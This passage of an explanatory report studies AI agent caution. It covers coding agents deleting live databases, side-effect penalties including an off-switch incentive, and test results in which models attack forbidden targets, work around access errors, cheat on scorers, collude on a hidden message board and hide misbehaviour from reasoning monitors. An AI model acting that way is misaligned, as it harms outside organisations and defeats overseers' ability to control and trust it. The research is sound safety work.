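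Amazon's support staff restored the database about 24 hours later from a snapshot that the owner couldn't see. The loss wasn't permanent, but the recovery didn't meet Waghmare and Sufi's condition that it must not require anyone else's help. The owner blames himself for delegating destructive commands and for never fully testing his backups.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and judge a reversible action to be irreversible. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin despite a freeze on code changes. SFist (2025) reproduces Lemkin's 18 July post about the deletion and reports that the agent claimed recovery was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion two days later in a post quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, and said that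 the company had backups. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and recovered his data.

### Why checking each step is not enough

The Terraform case also shows why a monitor that checks one step at a time can miss a drastic result. In the server records, restarts and deletions each make up 400 of 1,204 actions, or about 33 per cent. An alarm set to go off at any action with a probability below 1 per cent would not go off while the agent deleted 20 backups one after another.

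Adding up the improbability of the steps doesn't help, because 20 deletions and 20 restarts both total 20 × 1.1 = 22 nats. To tell them apart, the monitor would have to take into account that deletions accumulate while restarts leave the company unchanged.

Estimates of failure are also hard to combine. Lin and colleagues show that accurate confidence at each step does not imply accurate confidence in the whole run. For example, if each of ten steps has a 5 per cent chance of failure and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 per cent. That chance rises to 95 per cent if the failures always occur together and falls to 50 per cent if they never do.

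### Relative reachability

Some methods penalise consequences directly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many future options an action closes off. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. If y is out of reach, its reachability is 0. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

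d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

The agent then maximises its reward minus β · d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The server example needs only four states: the old or the new system, each with or without the old backups. The agent can reach all four both at the start and after migrating, so with γᵣ = 1 the penalty for migrating is 0. After deleting the backups, it can reach only the two states without them, so d is 0.5. B therefore keeps its score of 9, while D falls to 8 − 0.5β. Once β exceeds 2, D ranks below the cheap provider (C), whose outages leave no lasting change. Once β exceeds 6, D also ranks below a restart.

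This penalty does not account for how little evidence there is about B, so a designer may want to combine it with the count-based penalty of 20/√n. The scores are then 4 for A, −1 for B, 6 for C and 7 − 0.5β for D. For any β above 2, the agent uses the cheap provider instead of attempting the migration or deleting the backups.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the reachability of states with the ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent several auxiliary reward functions and learns a Q-function Qᵢ for each. The agent's reward becomes

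R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could disable its off-switch without a penalty, because staying on makes it better able to pursue almost any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. Each had a simple task and a side effect that the reward did not penalize, such as pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. The auxiliary rewards were 30 random functions with no information about side effects.

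| Agent | Doesn't trap the crate | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put a rescued vase back in danger | Doesn't block a pallet meant for a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP with a perfect model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

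In the crate world, as few as five random functions were enough. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, so protecting arbitrary goals also protects the one the designers forgot. This is encouraging for cases like the backups, which are useful for many goals. But the worlds are tiny, and random goals on a real server might mostly concern details nobody cares about.

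Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, partly because of its baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with their design choices, and Krakovna and colleagues later got near-optimal results from an improved version in three grid worlds of their own.

### The baseline and the world-model

Each choice of baseline can create a bad incentive. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it has a reason to prevent all change, including change that people want. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent removed a dish from a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the agent compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. With this baseline, an agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break.

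Both papers therefore favour comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, but Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample to this too. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent at the wheel would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an agent on the company's servers could delete the backups without a penalty if a scheduled job was about to delete them anyway.

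The agent also has to predict delayed effects. In the off-switch test, it shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. AUP without a model failed this test because it compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which the agent can still disable it. The value then appears to change by only 1, while a comparison with an actual shutdown would show a change of about 250.

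A perfect model is easy to supply in a grid world. Exact relative reachability also requires a value for every pair of states, and a system described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a trillion pairs. A practical version would have to use learned features, which could bring back the original problem. If a network represents a server with backups and one without them in the same way, it will calculate that deletion made no state harder to reach. In the Terraform case, an agent that expected `terraform destroy` to remove only duplicates would have calculated a penalty close to 0.

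### Declaring what can be undone

Developers can avoid some of these calculations by recording in advance which tools have reversible effects. Waghmare and Sufi sort 536 tools for AI agents into five classes, from R0 for tools that change nothing to R4 for tools with effects such as disclosing information to outsiders. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. *POLAR* (2026) calculates a graded score for each action from a structured description of the tools and what they affect. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that an agent can reverse exactly from those it can only compensate for. It argues that a better model can't make an action easier to undo, so developers have to change the tools instead. That seems right once the action has happened, though a better model might have chosen a different action.

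Waghmare and Sufi's labels are uncertain. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, only 75 matched the original. Their experiments also show that recovery depends on what happens afterwards. For instance, restoring a saved file can erase a colleague's later work. Asking for permission also has a drawback, since their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack.

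### What novelty is still good for

A novelty score needs no list of harms, no baseline and no model of consequences. It is also informative wherever people seldom take drastic actions. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible actions are drastic, and that half of the drastic actions and 5 per cent of the others look unfamiliar. A novelty alarm would flag 545 actions, of which 50 (about 9 per cent) would be drastic, compared with 0.5 per cent of the unflagged actions. That is a good reason to check flagged actions, but the alarm would miss half of all drastic actions.

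If Waghmare and Sufi's classifier doesn't recognise a tool and has no trustworthy description of it, it assigns the tool to R4 and asks for approval. This will often be a false alarm, but a false alarm does little harm compared with an unknown tool that destroys data.

Better representations could make novelty a better indicator of drasticness. Text about deleting a last backup often goes on to describe the loss, so a language model may learn to distinguish the last backup from one of many. If its features reflect that difference, deleting the last one will look unusual even though the command is routine. In the Terraform case, the agent had recommended keeping the new website separate from the course platform, and the owner overruled it to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. The model evidently had some information about the risk, but it still proposed the destructive command later.

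Better features can't make a frequent action rare, however, so D would still look familiar after 400 recorded deletions.

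## Caution that ordinary training produces unasked

Ordinary training can make an agent avoid risky or unfamiliar actions even without the penalties, limits and worst-case planning described in earlier sections. The amount of protection this caution offers depends on what triggers it.

### The hot stove effect

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both are worth 0 on average. The learner starts with the gamble, keeps a running average of its payoffs, and switches to the sure payoff once that average falls below 0. Half of these learners lose on the first try and never gamble again. About 25 per cent are still gambling after 10 rounds and 8 per cent after 100, and all of them eventually stop. When a learner stops, it values the gamble at −0.57 on average, and it never corrects this estimate because it collects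 no more data on the gamble.

A learner that overrates an action keeps choosing it and soon sees the mistake, but if it underrates an action it stops choosing it, so the mistake remains. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and then avoids cold ones too. They conclude that learning is biased against risky and new alternatives. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) reviews studies that use the same mechanism to explain risk aversion and mistrust in people.

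The effect can make a learner give up an action that is better on average. Suppose the server agent learned by trial and error, knew that a restart (A) always yields 5, and used the cheap provider (C) until C's observed average payoff fell below 5. An outage in any of the first five uses would be enough to make it stop, and there is a 41 per cent chance of one. Overall, the agent would abandon C about 56 per cent of the time, although C yields 7 on average.

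The bias can appear even when the learner doesn't avoid an action completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that observes two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. It then observes ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is not. When the first two average 1, the ten later payoffs bring the expected final average down to 1/6. When the first two average −1, the single later payoff brings it up only to −2/3.

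Over all cases, the final average is −0.141 if the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and −0.705 if they have a standard deviation of 5. More variable actions therefore look worse. The bias fades as the samples grow, and a learner that sampled more after a bad start would be biased in the opposite direction. Denrell also shows that Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, have no bias on average. But if payoffs and prior are both normally distributed, most of these learners end up with an estimate below the prior mean.

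### Why ε-greedy learning avoids gambles

Exploration makes the learner try the gamble again, but this doesn't always solve the problem. A common method called ε-greedy picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff so far. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves that a learner using this method can end up choosing the sure payoff with a probability approaching 1.

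The proof requires ε to fall towards 0, but slowly enough that the learner never stops exploring, as when ε is 1/t in round t. One of the actions with the highest mean must have a fixed payoff, and the other actions must have symmetric, continuous payoff distributions. The result also holds for the gamble between 1 and −1.

The learner's total winnings from the gamble rise and fall at random. While the total is above 0, the gamble looks better and the learner takes it with probability 1 − ε/2. The learner takes the gamble only by exploring, with probability ε/2, while the total is below 0. The total therefore changes quickly when it is positive and slowly when it is negative, so it is negative most of the time. With ε fixed at 0.1, the total is positive in only about 19 per cent of cases after many rounds, and the learner takes the gamble about 22 per cent of the time. With ε fixed at 0.01,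 the learner takes the gamble only about 7 per cent of the time.

In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan found that the risk aversion persists when payoffs are lopsided. When every action had a variable payoff, the learner still favoured the less variable ones, though not exclusively. It could also take a long time to prefer a gamble with a higher average payoff. In one test, the sure payoff was 0 and the gamble paid anything from −1 to 1.2, averaging 0.1. A learner with ε = 1/t explores only about ten times in 10,000 rounds, so it can take very long to recover from an unlucky start.

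This caution isn't necessarily desirable. Haupt and Narayanan warn that a lender using such an algorithm might turn down applicants from groups with more variable credit histories, even if they are just as likely to repay.

They offer two corrections. One divides each payoff by the square root of the probability the learner had of choosing that action at the time. At ε = 0.1, this multiplies a payoff from the gamble by about 4.5 when the gamble looks worse and by 1.03 when it looks better. The total then moves in larger steps below 0, which makes up for moving less often. This restores neutrality between two actions with a mean of 0, one of them fixed, if ε falls more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the correction failed once there was a third action. Dividing by the probability itself gives an unbiased estimate of the payoff, but it overcorrects and makes the learner risk-seeking.

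The other correction works for any number of equally good actions. At step t, it adds ρ · √(log t / N) to an action's average, where N is the number of times the learner has chosen that action. If ρ is large enough, the learner eventually chooses each of the best actions equally often. In simulations, a ρ of 2 was large enough, but 0.02 was too small. The added term is an ordinary exploration bonus, so a designer who adds one to speed up learning may remove the caution without noticing.

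### Keeping away from the cliff

Exploration can also make an agent cautious if its random actions are dangerous. In a standard textbook example, an agent must cross a grid with a cliff along one side, and the shortest path runs along the edge. *Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019) gives the rewards as −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the cliff.

Q-learning and a similar algorithm called SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) learn different paths. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action, while SARSA's uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Q-learning therefore learns the path along the edge, even though the agent sometimes falls off during training. SARSA's target accounts for these falls, so it learns a safer path.

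Suppose the agent picks one of four moves at random 10 per cent of the time. Each step along the edge then has a 2.5 per cent chance of taking it over. Over ten steps, the chance of a fall is about 22 per cent, so with a penalty of 100 for falling, the average loss is about 22. A detour of four extra steps reduces the reward by 4, so it is better if it removes most of the risk. If the agent moves at random only 1 per cent of the time, the average loss from walking along the edge is about 2.5, and the detour is no longer worthwhile.

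*On-Policy Learning*, a textbook chapter, reports the same kind of switch in another small world. With 20 per cent exploration, SARSA learns a value of 9.27 for going right and 7.90 for going up, which leads to a more dangerous area. With 10 per cent exploration, the values are 13.04 and 13.95, so the agent goes up.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows a SARSA agent with 30 per cent exploration keeping its distance from the cliff, but notes that researchers often reduce exploration to zero during training. If they reduce it slowly enough, SARSA learns the shortest path. If training ends while exploration is still frequent, the agent may keep taking the longer route after it stops making random moves, because its Q-values still reflect the risk of a random move off the cliff.

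### What networks do with unfamiliar inputs

A neural network must produce some output even for an input unlike anything in its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, find that the outputs for such inputs often move towards the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained on 60 per cent cats and 40 per cent dogs, this is a 60 per cent probability of a cat. For a network that predicts a number and minimises squared error, it is the average number in the training data.

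Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They tested the networks on new kinds of input, such as sketches instead of photographs, blurred faces, and skin lesions of patients from other countries. They used a separate model to measure how easily the test data could be told apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' predictions came to the optimal constant solution. The pattern held for three different loss functions. The evidence is weaker for text than for images, because the test reviews were all ones that the network had misclassified.

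This happens because training makes each layer's weight matrix respond mainly to the few directions that matter for the training data. Much of an unfamiliar input's representation lies outside those directions, so it shrinks as it passes through the later layers. Each layer also adds constants that don't depend on the input, and once the signal is small, they determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues found that the combined effect of these constants is close to the optimal constant solution. They observed the shrinkage in small image classifiers and in a larger one, and proved a related result for simplified networks.

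Whether such a default leads to caution depends on the training loss. Kang and colleagues let networks either name the class of an image or abstain. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one would earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. As images become less familiar, the predictions of a network trained to predict these rewards therefore drift towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains more often.

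An ordinary classifier never abstained, because it had learned to predict the correct label and "abstain" was never the correct label. It earned rewards similar to the reward predictor's on familiar images, but fell further behind as the images became less familiar.

The default behavior also depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.05, always naming the same class would earn 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055 on average, and the reward predictor would default to guessing. Kang and colleagues describe the optimal constant solution as the maximally cautious prediction, but acting on that prediction can still be reckless. If the server agent used a network with one output for each action, the average payoffs for actions A to D would be 5, 9, 7 and 8, so in a very strange situation it would tend to migrate (B), or to delete the backups (D) if it couldn't migrate.

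Some unfamiliar inputs have the opposite effect. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, its internal signals grew instead of shrinking, which moved its predictions away from the default. Random specks on photographs of faces had a similar effect on a network that estimated age. The network predicted higher ages, possibly because the specks resembled wrinkles. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action might likewise find inputs that strongly activate its network, in which case reversion would fail where it would be most useful. Kang and colleagues leave multi-step methods such as Q-learning to later research.

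The later paper *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finds a similar default in language models. Finetuning trains an existing model further on example questions and answers. When a question is unfamiliar, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions tend to have. In tests on multiple-choice and trivia questions, the models' answers moved towards that kind of answer as the questions became less familiar. A model should therefore default to "I don't know" if the unfamiliar finetuning examples mostly give that answer, and to inventing confident answers if the examples contain confident ones.

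### Agents that can run out of resources

An agent can also become cautious because a loss would stop it from earning anything more. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards add to or reduce a budget. An agent must stop when its budget reaches zero. It maximises expected total reward, with no term for risk.

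The risk of having to stop gives the agent a reason to play safe. But the agent can't lose more than its budget, which Jarne Ornia and colleagues call limited liability, and this gives it a reason to gamble. In their example, an assistant talks to a user who leaves once their satisfaction falls to zero.

| Action | Possible rewards | Average | Average when the agent can lose at most 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
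| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10 and one round left, the agent gives the extreme answer. With a small budget and many rounds left, it asks for more detail and builds up satisfaction slowly. With a large budget, it gives the moderate answer, which has the best average.

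If a loss exceeds the budget, the person who deployed the agent may have to bear the rest. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from −100 to −1,000 would not help, because the agent would still lose at most 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose raising the reward for outcomes that only a safer action can produce, such as the outcomes of asking for more detail. This may be impossible if every action can lead to the harmful outcome.

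The server agent would behave similarly if the company replaced it after its first outage. Using C instead of restarting a service gains 2 on average but carries a 10 per cent chance of losing all later reward, so it is worthwhile only when the later reward is below 20. An agent choosing between A and C would restart services until its last four decisions and then switch to the cheap provider.

These results describe agents that know all the probabilities and plan perfectly, which a trained agent may not do. In a small, informal test by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, some language models took the risky option in a three-round game only when the prompt let them reason at length.

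### What makes trained agents bolder

Other features of ordinary training favour risky and untested actions. An agent that picks the action with the highest of several noisy value estimates tends to pick an overrated one, online as well as offline, and an online learner discovers that an action is overrated only by trying it.

Exploration bonuses are designed to encourage untested actions. If the server agent were still learning online, the bonus from Haupt and Narayanan with ρ = 2 would add about 2.7 to the migration's average and 0.3 to each of the others. The migration's lead over the deletion would then grow from 1 point to 3.4.

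When an agent crashes in a simulator, it loses only the reward that the designer chose to subtract, and the simulation starts again. Suppose a shortcut succeeds one time in five and earns 100 when it does, while the usual route always earns 10. If the simulator doesn't penalize failure, the shortcut earns 20 on average and the agent learns to take it. If each failure in the real world means a loss of 50, the shortcut's average there is 20 − 40 = −20. The agent has limited liability, like an agent with a small budget, because its losses end at the reset.

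Some reward schemes don't penalize failure. If an agent receives 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, it loses nothing by trying, however unlikely it is to succeed. If failure instead carries a penalty of x and declining still earns 0, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds x/(1 + x). This threshold is 80 per cent for the penalty of 4 in the abstention task and 0 per cent without a penalty. A network trained without a penalty might also default to trying in unfamiliar situations, since trying earned more than declining on average during training.

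The balance between these forces depends on the training set-up. A large enough exploration bonus cancels the hot stove effect in simple problems, but that result doesn't show how the forces combine in a large network.

### What triggers the caution

| Source of caution | What the agent avoids | When the caution weakens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hot stove effect | Actions that did badly early on, which are more often the variable ones | The agent gathers more data or receives an exploration bonus |
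| SARSA near a cliff | Places where a random slip would be costly | Exploration falls to zero during training |
| Reversion to a constant | In unfamiliar situations, actions with a low average reward in training | The input strongly activates the network, or the training loss favours a bold default |
| Survival pressure | Losses that would stop the agent | The task is nearly over, or the budget is large |

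None of these triggers is the size or permanence of an action's effects. Deleting old backups earned a reward of 8 all 400 times, so an agent that learned from those rewards would have had no bad luck with it. Deletion also causes no outage, so it wouldn't lead the company to replace the agent. Even if the last backup looked unfamiliar to the network, the network's prediction for deleting it would drift towards 8.

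An agent could learn to avoid deleting backups if its training included a disk failure after the backups were gone and the reward reflected the loss.

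## How cautious trained language-model agents are

Language models go through more kinds of training than the simple learners in the previous section. They first learn to imitate human text, and developers then train them to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and complete tasks. Any of these stages could make a model more cautious or less. Some researchers measure caution by offering a model gambles and recording its answers, while others give it tools and count how often it exceeds its instructions. Models mostly answer the gambles conservatively, but recent ones have also attacked real organisations' systems during tests.

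### Answers about gambles

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested 30 language models. They asked each model 180 times whether it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor, shuffling the order of the options. They also asked it 100 times how much of $10 it would put into an asset that was equally likely to double the investment or lose it all. The models leaned towards risk aversion overall, but their average investments ranged from $0.71 for Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat to the full $10 for a small open model. Models that described themselves as risk-loving tended to invest more. Models' ranks by amount invested out of $10 explained a little over half of the variation in their ranks when the sum was $100 or $500.

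The amounts invested are a rough measure of risk aversion. The bet breaks even on average, so a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent to the amount, and a strictly risk-averse one would invest nothing, not even $0.71. The models may have been repeating what a prudent investor typically says.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran a more controlled test on twelve models. Each model chose between assets described by their expected return and standard deviation. For example, one asset might have an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Under the mean-variance objective, with returns written as decimals, an agent prefers the first asset once θ exceeds about 4.7. By varying the numbers, they could estimate how heavily each model weighed risk against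 return. All twelve were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so customers offered the same assets could end up with quite different portfolios depending on which model they used.

The models ranked assets consistently, but irrelevant changes affected how strongly they preferred one to another. Moving an option within the menu could change its score, as could adding a third asset that was clearly worse. These effects changed the choice only when a model was close to indifferent. Buchanan and Foster required the models to answer in a single token, which they compare to fast, intuitive judgement in people. An agent that reasons at length before acting may choose differently.

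Other tests found that a model's apparent caution can depend on the wording or language of the prompt. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), prompts meant to change risk attitudes clearly shifted the scores of two models that had received no training beyond imitating text, but had a less distinct effect on reasoning models. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared answers simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini with those of real survey respondents. Both models were generally more risk-averse than the respondents, and their results differed significantly between English and Chinese.

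All of these gambles have known odds or a known spread of outcomes, so they test only aversion to chance. Like the risk-averse server agent, a language model could turn down every risky investment in these studies and still run a destructive command.

### Whether alignment training shifts the answers

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest makes it more risk-averse. They fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on about 60 examples for each of the three principles, with each example pairing a good answer with a bad one. They trained a separate model on each principle and a fourth on all three.

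The original model invested $6.98 of the $10 on average. The model trained for harmlessness always invested exactly $5, the one trained for helpfulness averaged $4.98, and the one trained on all three principles averaged $1.82. The last model described itself as risk-averse about 98 per cent of the time. When it had to divide money between shares and government bonds, using average returns from past recessions, it put 4 per cent into shares, while the original model put in 43 per cent. It remained the most cautious of the models even when Ouyang and colleagues instructed it to be risk-loving.

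Ouyang and colleagues suggest that all three principles share an emphasis on avoiding harm. But the model trained for harmlessness alone always called itself risk-neutral, which does not fit that explanation well. The combined model had also received about three times as many examples as each of the others, so the amount of training may have mattered as much as its content. Training may also have damaged the combined model, which could explain some of its apparent caution. When it read companies' earnings calls to predict changes in their investment, its average score was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its forecasts were no longer useful.

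Ouyang and colleagues used only 180 examples and held back a quarter of them for testing. Their experiment shows that a little fine-tuning can change a small model's stated attitude to risk, but it is weak evidence about the much larger training programmes behind commercial models. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to closely match a chosen level of risk aversion. Developers can therefore adjust risk aversion directly, whatever alignment training does to it by default.

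### OpenAI's tests of what agents do

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the workplace tests, agents used email, web browsers and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. Two other tests began just after something had blocked the agent. In the last test, the agent had an extremely hard hacking task and could reach a weaker target that it had no permission to attack.

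| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any misaligned outcome in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without those rules | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Destructive actions, without those rules | 2.9% | 0% |
| Defying a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
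| Attacking the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |

These are large improvements. OpenAI built the two blocked-agent tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have been trained on them. The rates don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI made many of the tasks unusually tempting and left out the released model's safeguards.

The written rules reduced Sol's misaligned outcomes by more than half and its destructive actions from 2.9 per cent to zero. Sol could evidently avoid destructive actions but often needed an instruction to do so. Astra improved only slightly with the rules, probably because it had already learned much of what they require. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow rules of this kind, so its caution is not a by-product of ordinary training.

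To estimate behaviour in ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. Sol and Astra each produced a new final turn, and another model simulated the results of their actions. A monitor then flagged anything that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Sol 73 times (about once in 740 tasks) and Astra 34 times (about once in 1,600). Milder flags occurred in 19.5 per cent of tasks for Sol and 13.6 per cent for Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a service's secret credential and used it to read messages.

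OpenAI attributes such behaviour mainly to eagerness to finish the task and to treating an action as allowed unless it is clearly prohibited. An agent that was generally reluctant to take drastic actions would not need a prohibition for each one.

The fall in flags may overstate the improvement. OpenAI's monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Mentions of a possible test also appeared in 9.6 per cent of Astra's replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks with such mentions from either model, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, but a model can recognise signs of a test without mentioning them. Apollo Research, which independently tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found mentions of a possible test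 in 41 per cent of samples at one setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

### The opposite result in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a less reassuring result on 28 September 2026. It gave agents difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The internet was also simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

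Astra therefore did better than Sol in OpenAI's test with a forbidden target and worse in AISI's. Astra's greater skill may explain part of the difference, because the 29.2 per cent counts only completed attacks, and a weaker model might try and fail. But AISI reports that Astra's rate of unsanctioned activity was also higher more generally. The temptations also differed. OpenAI's training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the effect seems to have carried over better to the forbidden target than to the apparently open internet. OpenAI says that its result of zero provides limited evidence about other tasks.

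Clearer instructions also helped a great deal here. In earlier AISI results, which OpenAI included in the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. The 12 per cent rate is well below the 29.2 per cent that AISI published later that month, so neither should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

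AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its test. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated offers little protection, because the belief can be wrong. In earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their scope.

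Later that September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, while Sol never succeeded. That test measured skill at an assigned attack, so it is no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is more or less cautious.

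### Incidents on real systems

Most incidents are reported without a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. We can't tell from the two databases that coding agents deleted, for example, how often such agents delete data. One incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is more informative because AISI counted all the runs. On 28 July 2026, it set agents a hacking challenge 122 times with live internet access, and it found 19 actions beyond the test's scope in 10 of the runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that these actions were directed at real people and organisations.

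Nine of these 10 runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 (about 21 per cent), and one came from Sol, out of 35 (about 3 per cent). Sol's rate is very uncertain, because one case in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per cent. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers for Sol. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The test shows how these models behave when someone asks them to attack a system without fully specifying the limits, which encourages boldness.

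The largest incident took place earlier that month, when agents in a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents were trying to trick the test's scoring program into accepting false solutions.

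noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the number of agents that joined the attack at 700, or about 58 per cent. This can't be read as 700 separate decisions to be reckless, because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and influenced one another. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. OpenAI later tested its models with a planted message board that urged them to misbehave. Sol followed the board's instructions in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

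Anthropic has tried to estimate how common such incidents are. Its Claude models had exceeded their limits in four cybersecurity tests after a partner's mistake connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe or worse. This suggests that Claude rarely causes serious harm, although most of the transcripts probably gave it no comparable opportunity to do so. In the four tests, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Claude's actions there are therefore weaker evidence of recklessness than they would be if it had believed the setting was real.

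Cheating appears to be much more common than attacks on outsiders. In July, AISI reported that every model it tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

### Asking, stopping and refusing

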